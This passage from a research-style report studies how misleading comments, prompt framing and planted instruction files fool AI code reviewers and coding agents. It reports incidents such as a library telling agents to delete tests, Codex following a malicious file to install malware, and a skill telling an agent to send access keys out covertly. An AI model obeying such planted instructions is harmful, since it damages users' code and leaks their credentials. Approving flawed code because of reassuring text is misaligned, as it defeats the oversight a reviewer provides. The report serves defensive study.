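The two studies don't prove the original figures wrong. TriggerScope's creators saw no significant problem with the new version, but small choices in such a tool can greatly change the results. For example, when Samhi and Bartel ignored conditions whose values the tool couldn't work out, the false-alarm rate fell to 3.4%.

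Harmless apps also contain many conditions that look like triggers. In the large study, 98% of the suspicious conditions involved time, which apps use for countdowns, expiry dates and update checks. Samhi and Bartel describe an app that helps students cheat in exams by making the phone vibrate when a friend texts the answer. It waits for a particular message and then acts covertly, but it does what its user wants.

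The method is more useful for finding malicious code in an app that an analyst already suspects. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand using the tool's results, they could locate the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

### Asking a language model what the code is for

A language model can use names, comments and general knowledge to infer what a program should do. This gives it some of the information the older tools lack, but it can also lead the model to explain away a real attack.

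Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source server programs for *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They gave AI agents only the compiled versions, which lacked comments and most of the original names. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The models also reported a backdoor 28% of the time on programs that had none.

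In one failure, Claude found the function with the backdoor and noticed that it ran a system command, but concluded that this was probably the program's normal way of running scripts. The program does have such a feature, but Claude never checked the source of this command, which was a message that anyone on the network could send.

A later ranking on the same benchmark, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that one model can find about as many backdoors as another with far fewer false alarms. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, and newer models have since replaced both. Compiled code is also harder to understand than the source code in a pull request.

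### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a company receives 100,000 pull requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It finds 9 of the 10 attacks but also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 500 alarms is real.

Catching every attack would add only one real alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes a much larger difference:

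| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.03% | about 30 | 23% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 90% |

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers often test detectors on sets with many malicious samples. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software. IntelGuard, which combines a language model with a store of known threats, performed best overall. It detected 93.8% of the malicious packages, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct.

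Those figures imply that IntelGuard wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless packages. With the same error rates, a detector run on the 100,000 pull requests would raise about 1,500 false alarms to find 9 attacks. Using a language model doesn't guarantee good results, since SocketAI, which also uses one, missed more than half of the malicious packages. A static analyser caught 98.7% of them but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones.

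Too many false alarms can leave a team less safe. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes detectors for the Python registry PyPI with false-alarm rates of 15% to 30%, leaving analysts more than 4,000 false alerts to check each week. Some organisations respond by making their tools less strict or turning them off.

A well-tuned detector can keep the review workload small. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On average, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. These counts don't include the malicious packages it missed, and a stricter threshold normally means more misses.

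Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, reports a similar improvement for pull requests. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the company's AI reviewer, which checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Early prototypes had a false-alarm rate of more than 10%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. After six months of work, mostly on the prompts and test data, the team reported a rate of 0.03%, or about three a week.

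In a later version, a cheap model screens every change and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious, for example by looking up the contributor's history. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this reduced false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. This is a clear improvement, but the test is too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless changes would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on 690 of them, and it would raise about 40 a week at Datadog.

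### When the code has no harmful behaviour

Unlike a logic bomb, a renamed variable that misleads an assistant adds no harmful behaviour for a good enough tool to find. The program does exactly the same thing before and after the change, so any method that judges programs by their behaviour must give both versions the same verdict. If the original program is harmless, even a perfect checker, which Rice's theorem rules out, would correctly approve the altered file.

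A tool that reads the text would notice the new name, but it would need a rule for which names are dangerous, and the answer changes from one model to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* expresses this dependence in a formula for an agent's behaviour:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)

This is the probability that the agent takes action a. It depends on the model's learned numbers (θ), the current request (x), the surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions (e), stored memory and settings (m), and the state and rules of the software that runs the model (h). The analysis uses the formula to describe a planted rule that waits for a trigger. Such a trigger can combine several of these elements, which creates too many possibilities to test in practice.

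The same problem arises with a misleading file, which is only one part of e. Suppose a team wants to know whether a file is safe for its developers, who use five models in each of four agents. If it tries 50 typical tasks, each with 20 selections of other project files, it has 20,000 combinations to test. Testing each one ten times would take 200,000 runs, and replacing one model would make a fifth of the results out of date.

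Ten runs may also be too few. If a file misleads a model in 5% of attempts, as happened with one model in the NameTrap experiments, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent runs will all produce safe code. The team could then approve a file that would later mislead the same model, or would mislead a different model much more often.

Scanners and tests can still examine the code the assistant writes, since that code does have a behaviour. But the flaw may be a missing check, which is hard to notice, and finding it doesn't reveal which file led the model to leave the check out. If the assistant kept a log of its context, an investigator might be able to reproduce the mistake. Štorek and colleagues found that assistants use settings that make a model's answers consistent from one attempt to the next.

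## How reliable is an AI reviewer's verdict when the material misleads?

A false reassurance in a comment or description can lead an AI reviewer to approve code it would otherwise have rejected. To measure this effect, researchers have given models the same code several times, changing only the text around it.

### False comments in the code

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of code in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. The experiment varied the comments in eight ways and left the code unchanged. Some versions had no comments, and others had accurate, neutral or subtly wrong ones. The main test used comments that falsely claimed somebody had already approved the code or that another system made it safe. Thornton added three more elaborate kinds of false comment to only 30 of the samples.

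Five commercial models reviewed all the versions. Three open models reviewed only the code without comments and the code with the main false comments.

| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
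| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The statistical test uses the last two columns. If false comments make no difference, a model should be about as likely to find a flaw it had missed as to miss one it had found. Perplexity's model had the worst split, with five flaws newly missed and two newly found, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. None of the eight results was statistically significant. Across all the models, the false comments coincided with 48 new misses and 53 new finds.

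This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. Even if the comments had made a model miss five flaws and helped it find none, the result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The test also concerns averages, while an attacker needs only one flaw to get through. The smallest model changed its verdict on 29 of the 100 samples. Thornton ran each combination once, so it isn't clear how many of those changes came from the comments rather than chance. Three of the five commercial models missed the same Java authorisation flaw when the false comments were present.

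Thornton found that the choice of samples explained most of the apparent improvement in detection with the more elaborate comments. The 30 samples that received these comments included no Java, the hardest of the three languages. Even without comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 and 90.5% in the other 70.

Some flaws were hard to find regardless of what the code comments claimed. Four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that lets an attacker learn a secret from how long the program takes to respond. Three missed a flaw in which something can change between a permission check and the action it allows. Thornton considers the models' inability to spot such flaws a bigger danger than false comments.

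The samples were 15 to 60 lines long, and all of them contained a flaw, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Thornton also wrote the comments in advance and never revised them. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested four detectors built on small open models or the GPT-4o family. False comments adapted to the detectors' replies hid more than 90% of the flaws that the detectors had caught without them. The two results are compatible, but Thornton's is no guarantee against an attacker who can practise on the same reviewer that a team uses.

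### Is it safer to remove the comments?

Thornton tested four automatic defences on four of the commercial models. The first removed every comment. The second reviewed the code with and without comments and reported every flaw found in either review. The third ran a static analyser, then had the model check the analyser's findings. The fourth searched for suspicious comments and warned the model about them.

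| Defence | All four models | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | |
| Remove comments | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Review twice | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Add static analysis | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
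| Warn about comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

Removing comments lowered DeepSeek's detection rate by four points and Perplexity's by one. Thornton concludes that weaker models depend on comments to understand code, and advises against removing them. The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek's rate fell back to 89%, the same as its rate on uncommented code in the main experiment, where Thornton's own test showed that the same four-point difference could have been due to chance. And Perplexity's model had the highest rate of all on uncommented code, so it wasn't weak.

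Static analysis gave the best results, but the benchmark favoured it. Thornton had checked that static analysers could detect every flaw in the set, so the analysers' hints would usually have pointed the model to the right answer. In a real project, the analyser will miss some flaws and flag a lot of harmless code.

The gains in the table may also be overstated. Thornton tested the defences on several kinds of misleading comment, probably including those used only in the 30 easier samples. The row without a defence covers only the main false comments. This difference would explain how warnings could raise three models' detection rates without helping them catch anything they had missed before. The last column is probably a better guide than the percentages.

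An instruction to the model can also help. In the main experiment, the false comments led to 14 new misses among the commercial models. The number fell to 4 when Thornton told the models to treat all comments as untrusted. It fell only to 10 with a prompt that prescribed a fixed method for tracing data through the code. Thornton suggests that the method kept the models from noticing flaws that didn't fit it.

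Instructions of this kind did little to help the detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested when the comments were adapted to the reviewer. The best protection in their study came from a separate model that removed only comments whose claims could not be verified from the visible code. This keeps some of the useful context that Thornton worries about losing, but it adds another model whose mistakes can affect the verdict.

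### Long files and repeated reassurances

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tests whether comments in code can mislead AI reviewers. Customers can run small programs on Cloudflare's network, and the company checks these scripts for abuse. After finding some with comments addressed to AI reviewers, its researchers added false safety notices as comments to 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven unnamed models to judge the scripts, making a total of 18,400 calls.

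Without the notices, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. The detection rate was 53.3% where comments made up less than 1% of the file and 99% where they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare's explanation is that a few reassurances can influence a model, but a great many look like fraud.

Individual models differed widely. The flagging rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% when a script contained a moderate number of notices. Another model flagged 91% of the scripts when each contained 1,000 notices. Small numbers of notices had little effect on one flagship model, and its flagging rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000 notices.

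File size made a much bigger difference. The models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without false notices.

File length may also explain much of the result about the ratio of comments to code. The files with the lowest ratios were probably also the longest, because twenty comments are a smaller share of a long file than of a short one, and the models judged long files badly even without added comments. Cloudflare would have to compare files of similar length to separate the effect of the ratio from that of length. Its breakdown by file size includes one group in which a moderate number of notices raised detection by 4.9 points.

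Long files are difficult to review partly because some don't fit in a model's input. The limit ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes of text, depending on the model, so Cloudflare shortened 47 of the scripts. A file of more than 3 megabytes was too long for every model, and shortening it may have removed the malicious lines. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious lines they did receive when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded them.

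Very large numbers of notices also caused some flagship models to return garbled text or refuse to answer. Cloudflare left malformed replies out of its detection rates, but a deployed system has to handle them. If it treats a missing verdict as approval, the script gets through even though the model never judged it safe.

One model's flag rate also rose by 14 percentage points when the notices in the comments were in Russian. Since all 100 scripts were malicious, this counted as better detection, but the same tendency could lead a model to flag harmless code by Russian-speaking programmers.

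### Why the two studies can both be right

Thornton found that false comments had hardly any effect and advises against removing them, while Cloudflare found a large effect in some conditions and recommends removing them. The two disagree less than it seems, because the models in the two studies were given different tasks.

Thornton's models looked for a flaw in a few dozen lines. If a database query is open to injection, the fault is visible in the code, and a comment that calls the query safe is wrong. Cloudflare's models had to judge whether a whole script was abusive, which can depend on its purpose. The real scripts that prompted the study relayed internet traffic, which people do for both good and bad reasons. A comment about a script's purpose is relevant to that judgement, so a false one is more likely to change the verdict.

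The flaws in Thornton's samples were also easy to recognize. Most samples were short examples of well-known flaws, and the commercial models found about nine in ten without help. In Cloudflare's longer files, models often had weak evidence or none, so even a modest influence could change their verdict.

Whether to remove comments depends partly on who wrote them. A company reviewing its own developers' code would lose useful explanations, while a platform checking scripts from strangers would lose less because it has little reason to trust their comments. Reviewing the code both with and without comments avoids the choice, but it costs twice as much and probably produces more false alarms, because it keeps every flaw reported in either review.

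### The author, the wording and the earlier verdict

Besides comments, many tools give the model the author's name, a description of the change and the results of earlier checks. Such information can bias people in ways that psychologists call the halo effect, framing and anchoring. In the halo effect, a good impression of one thing, such as a person's reputation, affects how people judge something else. In framing, wording affects how people respond to the same facts. In anchoring, an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it.

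*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for all three effects, using 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and more than 2,000 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Only the information given with the code varied.

The halo-effect prompts attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The framing prompts emphasised either the delays from false alarms or the damage a missed flaw can do. The anchoring prompts reported that an automated analysis had marked the code as either safe or vulnerable. Each test also had a second wording, in case the results depended on a particular phrase.

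The average shifts were 18.4% for halo, 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for anchoring. These figures are easy to misread. They are not the share of verdicts that changed, nor are they percentage points. Shahriar and colleagues started from recall, which is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags, and calculated

relative shift = |R_alarming − R_reassuring| / R_neutral

Suppose a model flags 60% of the vulnerable functions when the prompt is neutral, 62% when the prompt names a junior author and 50% when it names a senior one. The gap between junior and senior is 12 percentage points, and the relative shift is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. If the neutral figure were 30%, the same gap would give a shift of 40%, so models with low recall look more suggestible on this measure. The published figures are averages over the languages, wordings and models.

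The averages also don't show how much the models differ. These are the gaps in recall for the C and C++ functions, in percentage points. A positive number means the model flagged more vulnerable functions when the information was alarming.

| Model | Junior or senior author | Danger of a missed flaw or of delays | Earlier verdict "vulnerable" or "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
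| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |

The author's reputation had little net effect on the three commercial models but strongly influenced the open models. Framing shifted every model's verdicts in the expected direction. GPT-5.2 went against earlier verdicts, finding fewer flaws when the prompt included an analysis result that marked the code as vulnerable.

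Information about a function's author can change a model's individual verdicts even when the net effect is small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was described as junior and 15 others only when the author was described as senior, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

Most of the framing gap in this table came from mentioning delays, which lowered recall by about 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt. Mentioning a possible breach left recall almost unchanged. A team could therefore weaken its reviewer by accident if the standing instructions include a sentence about keeping work moving.

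Like the anchoring tests, Thornton's most successful defence gave the model the result of an earlier check. In that benchmark, the code always had a real flaw that the result could point to. Telling Sonnet 4.6 that an analysis had marked the code as safe lowered its recall by about 12 points. A team might do better to pass on its analyser's warnings and leave out its clean results, though warnings can mislead a model into flagging harmless code.

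### More detections, but no better judgement

When alarming information raised a model's recall, it raised the false-alarm rate by almost the same amount. Across all combinations of model, effect and wording, each extra percentage point of recall came with a rise of 0.994 points in the false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the information to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less likely to flag code but no better at telling which code is vulnerable.

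This is why precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, stayed flat. The C and C++ set contained equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions, so with recall R and false-alarm rate F,

precision = R / (R + F)

If a model has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 55%, its precision is 60 ÷ 115, or about 52%. If alarming information raises both rates by 20 points, its precision is 80 ÷ 155, which is still about 52%. In the experiments, precision stayed between 49% and 55%.

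Those figures also show that the models could barely distinguish the vulnerable functions from the harmless ones. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 50%. The models had to judge each function without the rest of its project and explain the verdict in at most ten words, which may have limited their reasoning. A remark about the author can easily change a verdict that is close to a guess.

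The effect was smaller for flaws that are easier to recognise. The author's reputation changed recall by an average of 8.6 points for types of flaw that have a typical appearance in code, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and by 17.0 points for types that require careful reasoning about the program's state. This fits Thornton's finding that false comments did little harm when the flaws were mostly familiar.

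A reviewer may have reason to consider who wrote the code. Beginners may well make more mistakes, so a person with little time might reasonably look harder at their work. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't increase. That argument isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is harmful might reasonably become more suspicious of all beginners' code.

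GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the senior engineer. It described the wrong problem in five of them, was partly right about two, and identified the real flaw in two. A closer reading of the code should have produced more accurate explanations, so naming the engineer probably didn't make the model read more closely.

### When the prompt says that the code is safe

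*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports more complicated results. Its first version, released in March, had a title about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The revised version treats the problem as one of framing.

The researchers gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. The files had a median length of 707 lines, much longer than Thornton's samples. In the strongest reassuring condition, the prompt stated that the code was free of the specific type of flaw it had contained. The table shows the share of files that each model flagged.

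| Model | Vulnerable, neutral prompt | Vulnerable, reassuring prompt | Fixed, neutral prompt | Fixed, reassuring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

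GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every file to flagging almost none. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the group, lost only 6.9 points on the vulnerable files.

With the neutral prompt, the detection rates are high, but so are the rates of alarms on fixed files. A tool that flags 97% of vulnerable files and 96% of fixed ones gives its users almost no information. Some of the alarms on fixed files were correct, because the files contained other bugs. When the researchers checked 240 of these alarms by hand, a quarter pointed to a real bug, and for Opus 4.5 more than half did.

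The reassuring prompt made the two newer Claude models somewhat better at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones. Sonnet 4.5 flagged vulnerable files 1.7 points more often than fixed ones with the neutral prompt and 20.6 points more often with the reassuring one. For Opus 4.5, the difference rose from 7.7 to 17.6 points. With the reassuring prompt, both models appear to have dropped more false alarms than real ones.

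The researchers' check of the explanations supports this reading. Opus 4.5 correctly described the known flaw in only 54% of the vulnerable files it flagged with the neutral prompt, and in 61.5% of those it flagged with the reassuring prompt. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates suggests that it identified the real flaw in slightly more than half of all vulnerable files under either prompt. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives a little over 40% under both. Most of the detections that these models lost with the reassuring prompt may therefore have been files they had flagged without identifying the real flaw.

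If a team's pipeline blocks every change the reviewer flags, it stops a vulnerable change even when the reviewer flags it for the wrong reason. Reassuring material that persuades the reviewer not to flag the change removes that protection. If a developer instead reads the explanation and tries to fix the problem it describes, the real vulnerability may remain.

The test was also harsher than most real situations because the assurance was in the model's instructions, as if the user had given it. A contributor can only add claims to the change itself.

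### Claims made by the contributor

This paper and *Words Speak Louder Than Code* show, using simulated or private copies of review systems, that misleading information about a change can lead an AI reviewer to approve vulnerable code.

Simple claims were not enough to fool the two review tools that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. In 264 tests with ready-made claims about the author's authority or the code's correctness, only one helped the attacker, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the review. Such claims could even arouse suspicion, as when Claude Code wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments."

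When more persuasive text got a change approved, removing the text usually restored the right verdict. The tools had approved 32 vulnerable changes. They rejected 16 of these once the researchers deleted the description, and another 12 once the comments and commit message were deleted too. The tools had approved the other four even without misleading text, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit.

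Telling a model to ignore this information is less reliable than removing it. Shahriar and colleagues tried a detailed warning of this kind. With the warning, the share of detected flaws that misleading text could hide fell from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the five open models, it stayed above 39%.

However, removing the description can make an attack harder to detect, because a false description can expose it. Claude Code approved one of the vulnerable changes when it had a plain description, but rejected the same change when the description falsely presented it as adding a protection that it removed. A reviewer without the description could not have noticed the contradiction. An AI reviewer could still catch such contradictions if it gave a verdict on the code alone first and then compared the code with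 the contributor's description.

### Familiar functions with unfamiliar details

Code can also mislead a reviewer when nobody has made a false claim. Years divisible by four are leap years, except that a year ending a century must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a project's leap-year function wrongly treats every century year as an ordinary year, including 2000. A model asked what the function returns for 2000 may recognise a leap-year test, having seen many in its training data, and answer that 2000 is a leap year, even though this function returns false.

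Abstraction bias is a model's tendency to report what a well-known function usually does and overlook a small deviation in the code it was given. People who skim code make the same mistake. Removing comments and descriptions doesn't help, because the code's resemblance to something familiar is what misleads the model.

*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 usually misjudged programs containing such deviations, even after a warning. Newer reasoning models caught most of them but not all. Edits that don't change what the code does can also mislead a reviewer. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) found that, for five of the six models tested, 87% or more of the flaws a model had detected could be hidden by at least one of several such edits, compared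 with 44% for GPT-5-mini.

Both teams chose their changes to cause mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary code misleads a reviewer. For a function like the leap-year test, running it once with the year 2000 would show whether the reviewer was right. But a reviewer that runs unfamiliar code faces the danger that Friendly Fire demonstrated.

### Which of these results still apply?

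| Evidence | Most recent models tested | Relevance in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed false comments | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 | Recent models, since succeeded |
| Author, framing and earlier verdict | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 | Recent models, since succeeded |
| Assurance that the code is safe | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Somewhat older |
| False notices in long scripts | Seven unnamed models, spring 2026 | Impossible to tell |
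| Comments adapted to the reviewer | GPT-4o and small open models | Mostly history, except where teams run small models |
| Abstraction bias, main tests | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 | History |
| Meaning-preserving edits | GPT-5-mini | Older, and a small model |

None of the studies that name their models includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Some teams probably still use the recent commercial models in the table, since AI Now was testing agents with Sonnet 4.6 as late as summer 2026. Results for open models such as Llama 3.3 can stay relevant longer, because companies can keep using a downloaded model after better ones appear. Some do so for code they won't send to an outside provider.

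Newer models have generally been harder to mislead. With the reassuring prompt, detection fell by 59.9 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 21.9 for Sonnet 4.5 and 6.9 for Opus 4.5, though these models also differ in size and cost. The trend doesn't hold for every kind of misleading text. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to the author's reputation, but a sentence about the consequences of false alarms led both to miss flaws they had found without it.

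## Has any of this been seen outside research?

In 2026, text written to steer coding agents turned up in a published software library and on a company's computer, but neither case has led to confirmed damage. The better-documented incidents involved files that start a harmful program by themselves. Researchers built both the 0DIN case and Friendly Fire, so neither counts as an incident. The AI Now Institute calls its own attack a proof of concept.

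The table starts with the case closest to harmless-looking text that works through a model and ends with ordinary malware.

| Case | Did it depend on misleading a model? | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live test of unregistered package names, 2026 | Yes | Agents installed harmless test packages on company machines |
| jqwik testing library, May 2026 | Yes | One agent refused, and no named victim has come forward |
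| Instruction file for Codex, October 2026 | Yes | An agent tried to install malware, and a security product stopped it |
| Miasma, June 2026 | No | 121 affected repositories |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No | Malware reached at most 5,000 users |

### Honest documentation that agents followed

The Israeli researchers who found websites recommending unregistered packages ran their test on real companies. According to Schneier on Security, the first machine to run one of their packages belonged to a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more contacts followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

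A criminal could have registered the names first, but this account contains no evidence that one did. It also doesn't show how many of the installations came from agents rather than people.

### A testing library that told agents to delete code

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released a version that printed a line telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that people watching the tests in a terminal wouldn't see the line, but agents reading the raw output would. Link opposes generative AI and didn't want coding agents to use his library.

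The jqwik library deleted nothing, so any damage had to come from an agent that obeyed the line. In that respect, it resembles the harmless code in the renaming experiments. But the line was an open instruction to destroy files, so it is much easier to recognise than a misleading variable name.

Developer Ramon Batllet noticed the line in his logs two days later, after an automatic update had installed the new version. He examined the compiled library to find the source and reported the problem publicly. In the case he documented, Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. According to TechSpot, Batllet objected that if a less careful agent had obeyed, its user would have suffered the consequences.

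Accounts differ on whether any agent obeyed the hidden instructions. Snyk concluded on 2 June that the attack had mostly failed. IT Question Answer's *Java Developer Weaponizes Hidden Bot Instructions to Protect Open-Source Project*, which retells a report from The Register, describes a wave of developers whose agents had deleted their tests, but it identifies no victim or agent. A wave of deletions should have left records that somebody could publish, because missing test files are easy to notice and most projects keep a history that would show when they disappeared. Without such a record, the claim remains unconfirmed.

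Link's next version told agents not to use the library and to disregard its test results, and it no longer hid this message by default. The new instructions are milder than an order to delete files, but an agent that obeyed them would ignore evidence that its own code was faulty.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, gives better evidence of an agent acting on malicious text. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and its product stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious, so no code from the package ran. The agent was following an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder.

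The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an outside tool and install the package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there with Codex.

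Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security points out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. An attacker could have delivered the file that way, but this doesn't show that one did.

The researchers then repeated the attack on an isolated machine. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex ran the program specified in the file, although most of these attempts used a harmless substitute for the malware. The researchers had not found a similar file for Claude Code on any customer's computer, but they wrote one to test it. Claude Code obeyed roughly half the time and altered its own settings, which could have exposed the user's login token.

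OpenAI and Anthropic decide which folders their agents trust, and they could treat a folder that websites can write to differently from a project that the user controls. Forever Security therefore goes too far in arguing that the vendors have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to follow instruction files.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a similar file that somebody submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. The file was a packaged skill with instructions for an agent to send access keys to an outside address without mentioning it to the user. The instructions described this as "maintenance". The file had been active for nearly two months without any security product detecting it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't report that any agent followed the instructions.

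### Miasma and files that run by themselves

Editors, package managers and coding agents can run commands stored in settings files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) describes how a campaign called Miasma used such files to steal credentials. Some commands ran when a developer installed the project's dependencies or ran its tests. Others ran when someone opened the folder or started an agent, usually after a single prompt asking whether to trust the project.

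In the example SafeDep examines, one change to a public project, disguised as a routine update, added six files. Five existed only to start the sixth, a program that searched for keys to cloud services, GitHub and other accounts. It sent the keys it found to public GitHub repositories the attackers had created.

The tools that could start the program included Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several that contain no AI. The agent's software ran the command in its settings and didn't need the model to read it, so a model better at detecting malicious instructions would not have helped.

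SafeDep's total of 121 affected repositories measures how far the files had spread, not how many developers lost credentials. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the wave of 5 June contributed to 73 Microsoft repositories being disabled. SafeDep calls Miasma a worm, but Zscaler does not classify this wave as self-spreading and traces it to a contributor's compromised account.

Other attackers have used the same method. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects, after which the editor ran the attackers' code. It also cites three malicious packages that added commands to Claude Code's start-up settings, so their code ran each time a developer reopened the project.

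### An ordinary backdoor in a Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. The malware didn't use AI. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attackers had put their code ahead of the genuine extension's. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never started a conversation with Claude.

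The code sent the attackers details of the computer and its user, then tried to give them remote access. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor also said the attackers could not log in to most Windows and Mac computers, because the last step needed administrator rights. Even on those computers, the code had already sent the details, and the attackers' access key remained.

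By 2 November, neither company had explained how the copy was published under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it, and that Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

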